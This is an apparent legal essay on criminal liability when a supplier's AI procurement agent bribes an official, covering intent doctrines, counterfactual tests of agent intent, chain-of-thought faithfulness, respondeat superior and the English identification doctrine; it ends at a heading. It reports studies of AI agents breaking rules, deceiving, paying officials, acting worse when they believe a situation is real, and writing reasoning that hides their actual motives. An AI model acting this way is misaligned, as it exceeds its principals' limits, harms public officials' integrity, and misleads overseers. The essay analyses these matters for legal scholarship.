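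An explicit rule might not be enough either. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), twelve models acted as procurement chatbots with environmental regulations in their instructions. They frequently broke the regulations when compliance was expensive or when they faced social pressure. Stating the penalty could make this worse, because a model might then weigh the fine against the savings. A supplier that wrote "do not pay officials" into its agent's instructions would probably reduce the risk, but these results give little reason to think it would eliminate it.

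This research makes it harder for a supplier that did not foresee a payment to argue that nobody could have imagined an AI agent paying an official. By late 2026, anyone who looked into the subject could have learned that AI agents sometimes pay, collude or deceive to achieve a goal. But none of the experiments shows how likely a particular AI agent is to bribe a particular official, and being aware that such things happen falls far short of the practical certainty that knowledge requires.

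The same difficulty affects the engineer in the scattered-facts version, who had seen such payments in testing. If the tests used a different model or different instructions, the engineer would have reason to worry about the AI agent the supplier deployed, but would not know from the tests what it was going to do.

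## Can an AI agent's own purpose count as intent in law?

If nobody at the supplier foresaw the payment, only the AI agent could have had a corrupt purpose. Juries readily infer a human sales representative's purpose from their actions, but lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether a court could infer an AI agent's purpose the same way.

### The dispute over machine intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do. They worry that people who use AI agents could therefore escape any law that depends on intention. They propose objective standards, which ignore what anyone was actually thinking. A court would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from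 a human, the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI program would instead have to take reasonable care.

They justify this by asking why the law considers what people actually think. One reason is to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors of online threats to show that the speaker understood the fear he was causing, because people who worry about being wrongly convicted may stop saying lawful things. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and fear of prosecution does not stop it from speaking.

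This argument is weaker for bribery than for defamation and copyright, the two areas to which Ayres and Balkin apply it. The defendant in the tender case would be the supplier, whose managers can fear a mistaken conviction. If a lack of reasonable care were enough, the supplier could be guilty of bribery when it was only negligent. English courts once used a similar presumption against human defendants. Ashton (2021) recounts in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that in *DPP v Smith*, reported in 1961, the court treated a foreseeable result as intended if it was the natural consequence of the defendant's action. English law soon abandoned that rule, which had blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

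In *The Phantom Agent*, a reply to Ayres and Balkin, Gervais and Nay (2026) regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a fact about consciousness. Courts infer intent from conduct, and they already convict companies, which have no minds. American e-commerce statutes recognise contracts that programs make without human review, and the decision to deploy the program supplies the necessary intent. Gervais and Nay would have courts decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without settling whether the system is conscious.

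There is also a practical reason to look for intent in software. Some acts are wrong only because of the intent behind them. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out that the laws against such acts become unenforceable if nobody is willing to identify intent in an algorithm. Its example is competition law, which often prohibits conduct intended to drive rivals out of business. Bribery law has the same problem, since paying a consultant $40,000 is ordinarily lawful unless the intent is corrupt.

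Both sides want to hold humans responsible, and neither proposes to make AI systems legal persons. But they would disagree about an AI agent that hired the official's firm purely for its expertise. Under Ayres and Balkin's presumption, the agent could still be presumed to have intended to influence the official if that was a foreseeable result. A functional definition would depend on the agent's actual aim, which a court would need some way to discover.

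### Definitions that software could meet

Ashton takes his definitions of intent from criminal law and words them so that they don't require a human brain. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action could cause it, and aims at it. The supplier's AI agent could meet all four conditions. It could have submitted a bid without paying anyone, and it may have predicted that the fee would influence the official. The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill, so an AI agent that gave the payment a one-in-ten chance of working could still intend to influence the official.

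Showing that the AI agent cared only about the contract would not help the defence, because a person who pursues an end also intends the means to it. Ashton cites *Smith*, a 1960 English appeal in which the defendant had bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he still intended to corrupt a public official. But Ashton's own definition of a means covers only steps necessary to reach the goal, and a supplier with good equipment might have won the contract without the official's favour.

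Another part of Ashton's definition is too broad for bribery. If an agent has no obvious aim, he still treats it as intending a result if it foresaw that a different action would be less likely to cause that result and did not take it. The accountant released the $40,000 only because the invoice was due. But if she foresaw that the money might sway the official, this test would treat her as intending to influence him, because she could have held the payment back. A prosecutor who has to prove purpose needs a test that distinguishes her from the sales representative.

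Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer one. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurance money were coming anyway, Bob would not light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If something else were certain to destroy the car, he would light the fire all the same, so the loss of the car was a side effect. Leaving out a refinement for chance events, their behavioural definition is that an agent intended an outcome if

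**Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M\*)**

Here M is a model of which events cause which in the agent's situation. Γ represents the agent as a rule that gives its behaviour in any situation. M\* is the same model, except that a set of outcomes, including the one in question, is certain to turn out as it did, whatever the agent does. An outcome does not belong in the set if the agent would change its behaviour even with that outcome left out.

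Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been certain anyway. If the official had already decided to favour the supplier, the accountant would still have paid the invoice, but the sales representative would have kept his money.

Ward and colleagues tried the definition on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They gave it the goal of making a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. Under the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but did not intend the user to say "apple".

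The researchers acknowledge that a very broad range of systems that adapt their behaviour can count as having intent under the definition. Even a thermostat might qualify, because it would leave the heating off if the room were certain to be warm anyway. The definition therefore covers purpose only in a minimal sense. If "corruptly" also requires consciousness of wrongdoing, as the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Arthur Andersen* might suggest, a prosecutor would need other evidence of that consciousness.

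### Rerunning the tender case

If the supplier kept a complete log of the AI agent's instructions, documents and messages up to the moment of payment, investigators could restart the same model from that point, in a closed copy with no real money, and see what it does. Nobody can do this with a human sales representative. Because a model's output varies from run to run, investigators would need to repeat each version of the test many times and compare how often the agent pays.

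| Situation given to the AI agent | Payments to the firm in 100 runs (invented) |
|---|---|
| As logged | 62 |
| The supplier is already certain to win the contract | 5 |
| The contract is open, but the firm's owner has no say in the award | 9 |

The fall from 62 to 5 is far too large to be due to chance. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on that 57-point difference is about ten points either way. A fall from 62 to 55 would have been weak evidence of a real difference.

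By the definition, the AI agent paid in order to win the contract. But winning a contract is a lawful aim, and an honest buyer of bidding advice would also stop paying once the contract was certain. The last row is more damaging because the AI agent rarely hires the firm when the firm's owner cannot influence the award, even though the services are the same. If the AI agent had still paid in 60 runs, the fee would look much more like a genuine purchase. This comparison goes beyond Ward and colleagues' definition because it changes a fact about the firm instead of making an outcome certain.

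A rerun can mislead if the change alters more than investigators meant it to. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, an AI agent that reads that its contract is already certain might suspect a test. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes an experiment with 16 models in which some behaved worse when told the situation was real.

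The definition also excludes side effects that an agent knows are almost certain. Under it, an AI agent that hired the firm for its expertise, knowing that the money would reach the official, would not have intended him to receive it. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), proposes extending similar definitions to cover such results, because criminal law often treats them as intended. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money, for example, cannot excuse the passengers' deaths as a side effect. The unamended definition is probably better suited to American bribery offences that require a corrupt purpose. It could miss some cases under the UK Bribery Act, where a jury might find that a defendant intended a virtually certain result.

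If the AI agent had the same instructions in all five versions of the tender case, rerunning it would give roughly the same results in each, so the results would not show whether the people at the supplier wanted the payment, ignored a warning or knew nothing about it.

### Can a court trust the AI agent's written reasoning?

Reading the AI agent's reasoning would take much less work than rerunning the agent. A line noting that the official owns the firm, so a fee should help, would probably impress a jury, but the text a model writes on the way to a decision is not always the reason for it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that forms part of the model's computation from reasoning that only rationalises the result afterwards. A reader may not be able to tell which kind they are reading.

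*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several experiments that give reason for doubt. In some, researchers put a hint in a question, and models often based their answer on it without mentioning it in their reasoning. In other work, models kept writing long after settling on an answer. Questioning the AI agent afterwards would not solve the problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that written reasoning can influence a model's answer without the model acknowledging it. The Law Commission also warns that a model's account of how it reached an output may not be reliable.

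Reasoning tends to be faithful on difficult tasks, where a model needs it to perform well, according to work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than models without that training, though the study used only one type of hint. The paper also reports that some models leave key factors out of their reasoning, and that some model families are much easier to monitor than others.

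The supplier's AI agent had to find out who owned the firm, connect him with the tender and devise a pretext. It probably needed to write down some of this reasoning, so an incriminating passage in its log would deserve substantial weight. An innocent-looking log would deserve less, because the agent could have chosen the firm because of its owner without mentioning him.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers who rely on a model's written reasoning test whether it reflects what the model used to reach its answer. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is changed, the reasoning is weak evidence of how the model reached it. Investigators could delete the sentence about the firm's owner from the AI agent's reasoning and restart the agent from that point repeatedly. If it paid the bribe just as often, the sentence might have been irrelevant, or the agent might have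 worked out the ownership again from its documents.

### Why a corrupt AI agent would not make the supplier guilty

Even if all this evidence pointed to a corrupt purpose, nobody could prosecute the AI agent. It has no legal personality, which means it cannot hold rights or duties or be a party in court. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that AI is property in American law. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that expressly deny it personhood. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers holding AI agents responsible for their own crimes and finds the idea unsatisfying on practical grounds.

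The AI agent's lack of legal personality also protects the people behind it. Someone who helps or encourages another person's crime can be guilty as an accessory, but Ashton points out that there must be a crime to be an accessory to. Software cannot commit one, so its owner cannot be its accessory. The owner can still be guilty of a crime committed by using the software as a tool. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) describes legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's proposal to treat an AI program like a dog that attacks on its owner's orders. But nobody ordered or wanted the unforeseen payment.

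The Law Commission illustrates the gap with a company whose AI system writes to investors. The system learns that false statements persuade more of them to sign, and no employee reads the messages. Knowingly or recklessly making such statements to induce investors to sign is a crime in the UK, but the knowledge must be the relevant person's, not the AI system's. If prosecutors cannot prove knowledge or recklessness, nobody is criminally liable.

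The Commission discussed giving some AI systems legal personality as a potentially radical way to close such gaps in liability, but did not propose it and doubted that present systems were advanced enough. It noted that personality could also encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and perhaps give AI systems a reason to behave safely. But companies might use AI systems as "liability shields", and a system would need money or other assets before anyone could hold it meaningfully accountable. Lawmakers would also have to decide which systems qualify. Theorists have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as criteria, so tests like Ward and colleagues' might eventually help.

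The tender case shows why the objections are serious. The AI agent spends the supplier's money and has none of its own, so a fine against it would go unpaid or fall on the supplier. The supplier could also blame the convicted agent and try to keep the contract.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who thinks that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but they act through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such human behind it.

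Even if the AI agent were convicted, the supplier could not be convicted unless some rule attributed the agent's purpose to the supplier. Gervais and Nay believe that existing doctrines, including respondeat superior, can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it without making the system a legal person. English law is narrower, according to the Law Commission, because a company's guilt generally depends on what a natural person did and thought. Proof that the AI agent meant to bribe the official would therefore not establish the human intent missing from the prosecution's case.

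## Would US respondeat superior make the company guilty?

Under respondeat superior, US federal courts will attribute the corrupt purpose of any employee, however junior, to the supplier. If the sales employee committed bribery while doing his job, the supplier is guilty as well. But the doctrine only makes a company liable for a crime that a person committed, and if nobody except the AI agent had a corrupt purpose, there may be no such crime.

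### The sugar rebates of 1904

The federal rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), a case about secret discounts on freight. For most of 1904 the railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds, and federal law required it to charge every customer that rate. Its general traffic manager and his assistant, Fred Pomeroy, agreed by letter that a Detroit dealer, W. H. Edgar & Son, would pay only 18 cents. They wanted to keep the dealer from shipping by water and to help it compete.

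The shippers paid the full rate and then claimed back five cents per 100 pounds. One claim, for April and May, was for $1,524.99, the rebate on about three million pounds of sugar. The money ultimately came from the railroad's own funds. A jury convicted both Pomeroy and the railroad on six counts. The court fined Pomeroy $1,000 a count and the railroad $18,000 a count, a total of $108,000 for the railroad.

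The railroad hardly disputed these facts. It argued that Congress had no power to make a company a criminal, because a fine would take money from innocent stockholders who had had no chance to defend themselves. Neither they nor the board had authorised the rebates. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that no board could lawfully authorise a crime, so the argument implied that a company could never commit an offence of this kind. Older writers such as William Blackstone had believed that. The Court preferred a later treatise by Joel Bishop, who reasoned that a company acts through its officers and agents, so "their purposes, motives, and intent" belong to it as much as their acts do.

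The Court accepted that companies cannot commit some crimes, but said that rebating "consists in purposely doing the things prohibited by statute". It saw no good reason why a company should not answer for its agents' "knowledge and purposes" in crimes like that. A federal appeals court quoted this passage at length five years later in *Grand Rapids I Ry Co*. The justices' main reason was practical. Companies carried on most of the country's business, and making them immune from punishment would take away the government's only effective means of stopping abuses such as rebates. Diamantis (2016), in *Corporate Criminal Minds*, says that American courts had first adopted respondeat superior in civil cases for similar reasons of "public policy and convenience", not because it followed from what a company is.

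The Court was applying a rule that Congress had written into the Elkins Act, the statute against railroad rebates. The Act treated anything a railroad employee did within the scope of the job as the railroad's own act. Thomas recounts how lower courts then applied the same rule to statutes that did not contain it. By 1943 the Supreme Court considered an express provision unnecessary. Bribery prosecutions depend on this extension of the rule, because the federal bribery statutes don't specify when an employee's intent becomes the company's.

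### Who can make a company guilty?

The wrongdoer must be the company's employee or legal agent. Employees are easy to identify, so disputes are usually about outsiders. In *United States v. Hoskins* (2d Cir. 2022), prosecutors said that Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive of the Alstom engineering group, had helped arrange bribes in Indonesia as a legal agent of Alstom's American subsidiary. They had to show that the subsidiary wanted him to act for it, that he accepted, and that both understood the subsidiary to be in control. Hoskins worked for a different part of the group, and the court found too little evidence that the American company controlled him. The case concerned his own liability under the FCPA, but the same common-law test would normally decide whether an outside sales representative can make the supplier guilty.

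The wrongdoer must also act within the scope of the job. Courts read this condition broadly, as a boycott in Portland, Oregon, shows. Hotels and other local businesses had formed an association to attract conventions, and asked the hotels' suppliers to contribute an amount equal to 1% of their sales to member hotels. The hotels agreed to favour suppliers that paid and buy less from those that did not. One hotel's manager and his assistant testified that they had twice told its purchasing agent to take no part. The agent admitted receiving these instructions, but he had threatened a supplier anyway, out of "anger and personal pique" towards its representative.

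In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of Western International Hotels, which ran a hotel whose purchasing agent had threatened a supplier. Choosing suppliers was the purchasing agent's job, so the threat fell within its scope even though his managers had forbidden it. The judges reasoned that owners press managers to maximise profit, managers press their staff, and staff under that pressure are unlikely to take seriously a general order to obey the law. The company also keeps the profits of the crime. They added that Western could not avoid liability by issuing instructions without enforcing them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

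In practice, strictly enforcing its rules gives a company very little room to escape guilt. According to Thomas, a company can still be guilty however much it invests in compliance and however well its controls usually work. If the supplier had trained the sales employee every year never to bribe anyone, the supplier would still be guilty of his crime, although prosecutors might decide not to charge the supplier.

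*Hilton Hotels* is a slightly awkward precedent for bribery, which requires a specific purpose. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on the nature of the antitrust statute. Most offences under that statute do not require specific intent, and the court said that employees' acts are more readily attributed to companies under laws of that kind. But *New York Central* concerned a crime of purpose, and courts have since applied its rule to corrupt payments.

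### The intent to benefit the company

An employer is not guilty of a crime that an employee commits purely for someone else. The Fifth Circuit's *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962) concerned "hot oil", which is oil produced above a state's limit for each well. An oil producer named Thompson had nine wells in Texas, some of which could not produce as much as the state allowed. For about a year, employees of a pipeline company issued false receipts that credited those wells with oil from his other wells, or with oil that did not exist. Thompson paid them in cash and merchandise.

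Another employee made up the shortage of oil by having about 6,000 extra barrels a month pumped from wells that Standard Oil partly owned, so Standard was paying Thompson for oil that already belonged to Standard and its co-owners. The pipeline company discovered the scheme, checked its suspicions and reported them to the state regulator. Prosecutors then charged both companies. The Fifth Circuit reversed their convictions because the employees had meant to cheat the companies for Thompson's benefit. If the employees had meant to help the companies, the convictions could have stood even if the companies had gained nothing.

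Later courts have made the benefit requirement much easier to satisfy. Diamantis describes *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California*, a 1998 case in which a Sun-Diamond lobbyist defrauded the company to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, thought Sun-Diamond looked more like a victim than a perpetrator, but it upheld the charges because the lobbyist might also have had an intent, "however befuddled", to further the company's interests. Thomas quotes another scholar's view that judges have interpreted the requirement "almost out of existence".

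The tender case easily meets this condition, because a sales employee who wants an official to favour the supplier is trying to benefit the supplier, even if he cares mostly about his own commission.

### Somebody must have committed the crime

However broadly courts read these conditions, they still look for a guilty person. Thomas gives the extreme example of a hypothetical company whose directors vote to buy a foreign official's private business to win his favour. No director can approve the purchase alone. On a strict reading of the rule, no individual committed the act, and so neither did the company, even though the recorded vote would be excellent evidence for a prosecutor. A prosecutor would probably get round this by charging the directors with conspiracy. But conspiracy requires people who agree on a criminal purpose, and in the unforeseen-payment version there are none.

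In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that a company's intent depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. The government had brought a civil racketeering suit against cigarette makers for deceiving the public about smoking, and it had to prove an intent to defraud. The companies objected that the trial judge had found this intent in each company as a whole. The appeals court said that courts should examine the people who made, ordered or approved a false statement, and it doubted that a company could have a fraudulent intent that none of them shared. The companies still lost, because the evidence supported an inference that particular executives knew their statements were false.

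For a bribe, the equivalent people would be those who made, ordered or approved the payment. A human usually does at least one of these. In the tender case, the AI agent made the payment within limits a deployer had set, and perhaps nobody approved it.

Jurors may disagree about which employee was guilty. During the trial of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, the deadlocked jury asked Judge Melinda Harmon whether they all had to believe that the same employee had acted with corrupt intent. She told them that they could each have a different employee in mind, according to Fox News' *Andersen Judge Answers Key Jury Question*. None of the cases she had read was directly on point, which she called "terrifying to a district judge". Andersen's lawyers argued that if twelve people could not agree on who had broken the law, that was itself a reasonable doubt.

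The jury convicted the next day. All twelve jurors then said they had in fact agreed on one employee, whom they did not identify, according to PBS NewsHour's *Andersen Convicted of Obstructing Justice* (2002). One juror, whom Diamantis quotes, complained, "One person did one thing and tore the whole company down." According to CBS News, the jurors' agreement might have cured any error in the judge's answer. The Supreme Court later reversed the conviction because of other jury instructions and did not rule on the judge's answer, so that answer is weak authority.

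Even if Harmon was right, her answer would help prosecutors in the tender case only if the jurors blamed different employees, for example if six blamed the sales employee and six blamed his manager. It would not help with a juror who thinks only the AI agent wanted to influence the official, because that juror has no employee to name.

It is less clear whether a company can be guilty after a jury acquits the people who worked for it. In *Hilton Hotels* the jury acquitted the hotel's manager, and the Ninth Circuit held that the acquittal did not affect the company's guilt. But Diamantis cites a 1949 decision in which another appeals court reversed a dairy company's antitrust conviction because all the individual defendants had been acquitted.

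Companies often settle before a court decides whether they are guilty. In 2010 the bank Barclays avoided trial through an agreement in which it admitted violating American sanctions. The judge could hardly believe that prosecutors were charging no individuals. According to Diamantis, a prosecutor replied that they could not prove any individual guilty beyond a reasonable doubt. A supplier whose AI agent had paid an official might settle on similar terms because a trial would be too risky, even if its lawyers thought no employee had committed a crime.

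### Can an AI agent take the employee's place?

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of American case law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. The Restatement is not binding, and its drafters had much simpler software in mind and described this as the position "at present".

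The supplier's AI agent meets only part of the test in *Hoskins*. The supplier wanted the AI agent to act for it, and controlled it more closely than most employers control their staff, since the supplier could read its messages and switch it off. But a legal agent must also agree to act for someone else, and in agreeing takes on duties of loyalty. An AI agent can produce the words "I agree", but without legal personality it cannot owe anyone a duty, even though the industry calls it an "agent".

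Civil courts have nevertheless held companies to what their computers did, as in the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed when, at about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October 1969, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for a new premium and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office but didn't mention the accident. State Farm's computer then automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the crash.

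Under Kansas law, State Farm could waive its right to refuse cover only intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. The company blamed the "unyielding and unimaginative processes of a computer". The judges rejected this excuse, writing, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." They held that State Farm had intentionally waived its right, although no employee had decided to.

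*Bockhorst* is probably the best precedent for a prosecutor seeking to attribute an AI agent's decision to the supplier, because the court found a company's intent in what a machine did. But the case was about an insurance contract, and a ruling for State Farm would have let it keep a customer waiting for more than a month and then refuse to pay. Several employees also knew about the accident before the computer issued the policy, so the court could rely on what they knew. And the judges assumed that a computer only follows the information and directions its programmers supply, which does not describe well an AI agent that finds the official's firm and invents a consultancy. If nobody at the supplier knew about the firm, *Bockhorst* offers little help in proving a corrupt purpose.

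Arizona prosecutors had to decide whom to blame after an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe in March 2018 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency but was not watching the road. In 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

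Prosecutors gave little explanation for not charging Uber, and their decision binds no court. It also doesn't bear directly on corrupt intent, since the charge against Vasquez required only negligence. But negligence is much easier to prove than a corrupt purpose, and prosecutors still charged only Vasquez, the driver, although investigators had criticised Uber's safety practices as well as the driver.

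### Should courts extend the rule to AI agents?

The case for extending respondeat superior rests on the reasons courts gave for adopting it. In 1909 the Supreme Court feared that the government could not control business if companies were immune from punishment. A supplier that let AI agents handle its tenders could regain some of that immunity without anyone planning it. The Ninth Circuit's reasons in *Hilton Hotels* also apply to software. The supplier chose to delegate the work, pressed the AI agent to win, and kept the contract. If the supplier were guilty whenever its AI agent paid a bribe, its managers would have a strong incentive to limit the agent's spending and check whom it pays.

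Judges have extended the rule without Congress before. They applied it to one statute after another in the decades after *New York Central*, and the Supreme Court accepted the result. Supporters could add that a company receives the same benefit from a bribe whether an employee or an AI agent pays it, so it seems arbitrary to punish the company only when an employee does.

The reply is that criminal law must give fair notice of what it punishes, and that courts should read criminal statutes strictly. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had transported a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The statute covered any "self-propelled vehicle", but the Court thought most readers would picture something that runs on land. An aeroplane fits "self-propelled vehicle" at least as well as software fits "employee". A supplier that consulted the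 leading summary of agency law would also have read that a program cannot be a legal agent. And in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the Court held that judges may not unexpectedly enlarge a criminal statute and then apply the new reading to someone who has already acted. This rule would be a serious problem for prosecutors in the first case about an AI agent that paid a bribe.

Strict construction has limits. In *United States v. New York Central & Hudson River R. Co.* (1909), decided the same day as the sugar case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts should not enlarge criminal statutes but should still read them reasonably, in light of their purpose. The Court allowed the prosecution of a railroad that took part in a joint rate but had not published it. A supplier also has less reason to complain than the man with the aeroplane, since everyone in business knows that bribing officials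 is a crime.

Besides the problem of fair notice, a court that called the AI agent an employee would have no crime for the company to answer for, because software cannot commit one. In *New York Central*, the jury convicted Pomeroy as well as the railroad, and the rule made the railroad answer for a crime he had already committed. Before applying that rule to an AI agent, the court would have to create a new kind of offender. Congress is better placed than a trial judge to do that, perhaps by treating some algorithms as employees, as Diamantis has proposed.

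### The five versions of the tender case

Under the current federal rule, three of the five versions have a reasonably clear answer, and a fourth is clear unless a court combines what several employees knew.

| Version | Person whose crime could pass to the supplier | Is the supplier guilty of bribery? |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen payment | Nobody | No |
| Sales employee | The sales employee | Yes |
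| Senior manager | The senior manager | Yes |
| Scattered facts | Nobody | No, unless courts add up employees' knowledge and find a purpose in the total |
| Ignored warning | Possibly the senior manager | Open |

Even if a sales employee wanted the official to be paid, the supplier's lawyers could argue that no one person satisfied every element of the crime, because the employee had the purpose but the AI agent sent the money. Federal law mostly defeats this argument. Under section 2 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself is punishable as though he had done it. A sales employee who uses an AI agent to get an official paid has caused the payment, just as if he had sent an unsuspecting courier with an envelope of cash. Idly hoping for a bribe while setting up the AI agent for some other reason would not be enough.

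The choice of statute could also matter if the sales employee had never heard of the official's firm and was far from certain that the AI agent would pay an official. Section 666 would still cover the employee, but he might lack the knowledge that the FCPA requires for payments through third parties. Prosecutors could answer that the official owns the firm, so paying the firm is a way of paying the official.

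The sales employee's low rank would help the supplier only in a state court. According to Thomas, most states follow the Model Penal Code and hold a company liable for most crimes only if a "high managerial agent" committed them. Under such a state's bribery law, the supplier would probably be guilty in the senior-manager version but not in the sales-employee version. In federal court it would be guilty in both.

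The manager who ignored the warning was doing his job and hoped to win the contract for the supplier, so his conduct easily meets the scope and benefit conditions. The supplier's guilt then depends entirely on whether the manager is guilty, which depends on whether deploying an AI agent despite such a warning amounts to a corrupt purpose.

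## Would the English identification doctrine make it guilty?

An English court applying the identification doctrine would probably acquit the supplier if the sales employee was the only person who wanted the official paid, because few employees are senior enough to count as a company's "directing mind and will". The newer senior-manager test covers more people, but under either rule prosecutors must first find a human being who committed the offence.

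### A shipwreck, a supermarket and a bribe

The doctrine began with a civil case about lost cargo, *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915). A ship ran aground after poor maintenance made its engines fail, according to Lincoln's Inn (2018), a London society of barristers. The company that owned the ship could escape liability if the loss had happened without the company's "actual fault or privity". Mr Lennard, who managed the ship for the company, was at fault.

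The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the company could not separate itself from Lennard. Viscount Haldane reasoned that if Lennard was the company's directing mind, his actions were the company's own. He contrasted this with respondeat superior, the rule that makes an employer liable for what its employees do in the course of their work.

The version of the identification doctrine that criminal courts still apply comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 a poster in a Tesco shop in Northwich offered packets of Radiant washing powder for 2s. 11d., but a pensioner could find only full-price packets and had to pay the usual 3s. 11d. An assistant had put out the full-price packets the evening before, when the reduced ones ran out, without telling the shop manager, Mr Clement. Mr Clement had not checked the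 shelf, but he wrote "all special offers O.K." in his daily record. Magistrates fined Tesco £25.

The offence required no guilty mind, but Tesco had a defence if someone else was at fault and the company itself had taken all reasonable care. The House of Lords therefore had to decide whether Clement's carelessness was Tesco's own. The Lords held that it was not and quashed the conviction. Tesco had several hundred shops, and a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director ranked between Clement and the board.

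Lord Reid said that normally only the board, the managing director and "perhaps other superior officers" act as the company. Their subordinates do not, even those with some discretion. A more junior person acts as the company only if the board delegates part of its management functions to him, with "full discretion to act independently of instructions".

Lord Reid started from the premise that a company has no mind or hands, so "it must act through living persons". The remark is hardly a ruling on AI agents, because he was comparing companies with people and had no reason to think about software. But his method depends on that premise, because he finds the company's mind by choosing among human minds. Even if he had allowed for software, an AI agent with a set goal, a spending limit and a finance department checking its payments looks more like Clement than like a managing director.

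Six months later, the Court of Appeal applied the doctrine to bribery in *R v Andrews-Weatherfoil Ltd* (1971). Andrews-Weatherfoil, a heating and ventilation company, had given a job to Sidney Sporle, who chaired a London council's housing committee. Prosecutors said the job was a reward for steering building contracts to the company. According to the law report, the jury convicted both, and the judge fined the company £10,000 and sent Sporle to prison for six years for this and other corrupt deals.

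The prosecution relied on the minds of three men: Neuman, the managing director, who wrote to Sporle offering him the job; Allen, a "technical director", who helped draft the letter; and Williams, who managed a housing division. The trial judge told the jury that the company was guilty if any "high executive" had acted corruptly on its behalf. The Court of Appeal thought this much too broad. It said the jurors had to decide whether the "natural person or persons" had the status and authority that made their acts the company's. The court quashed the company's conviction because nobody could tell which of the three the jury had blamed, and Williams's position was unclear.

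The judge in the Arthur Andersen trial took almost the opposite approach when she told jurors that each could have a different employee in mind. An English prosecutor has to identify the person and show that his position was high enough. This is easier in a small company whose leaders pay the bribes themselves. Peters & Peters' *The identification principle and corrupt practices* (2016) describes how the doctrine led to the conviction of Smith & Ouzman, a family-run printing business and the first company convicted of foreign bribery after a contested trial.

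### Fitting the rule to the statute

In 1995, the Privy Council's *Meridian* decision seemed to offer prosecutors a more flexible approach. The facts are in vLex's copy of the judgment, *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission*. In 1990 a group of businessmen tried to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company and use its assets for themselves. Two of them, Koo and Ng, were investment managers at Meridian and used its money to buy a large stake in the target. New Zealand law required anyone with a stake that large to give notice as soon as they knew they held it. Koo and Ng deliberately gave none, and Meridian's board knew nothing about the purchase.

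Meridian argued that it could not report what it did not know. Koo and Ng were not on its board, so under a strict reading of *Tesco* their knowledge might not have counted as the company's. Lord Hoffmann nevertheless held that it did. He said that when a law is meant to apply to companies but the usual rules of attribution would defeat its purpose, a court must create "a special rule of attribution" for that law. The court does this by asking whose act or state of mind the law was meant to treat as the company's. Koo and Ng had authority to buy the shares, so their knowledge counted as Meridian's for the duty to report those shares.

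### The executives who could not do the deal

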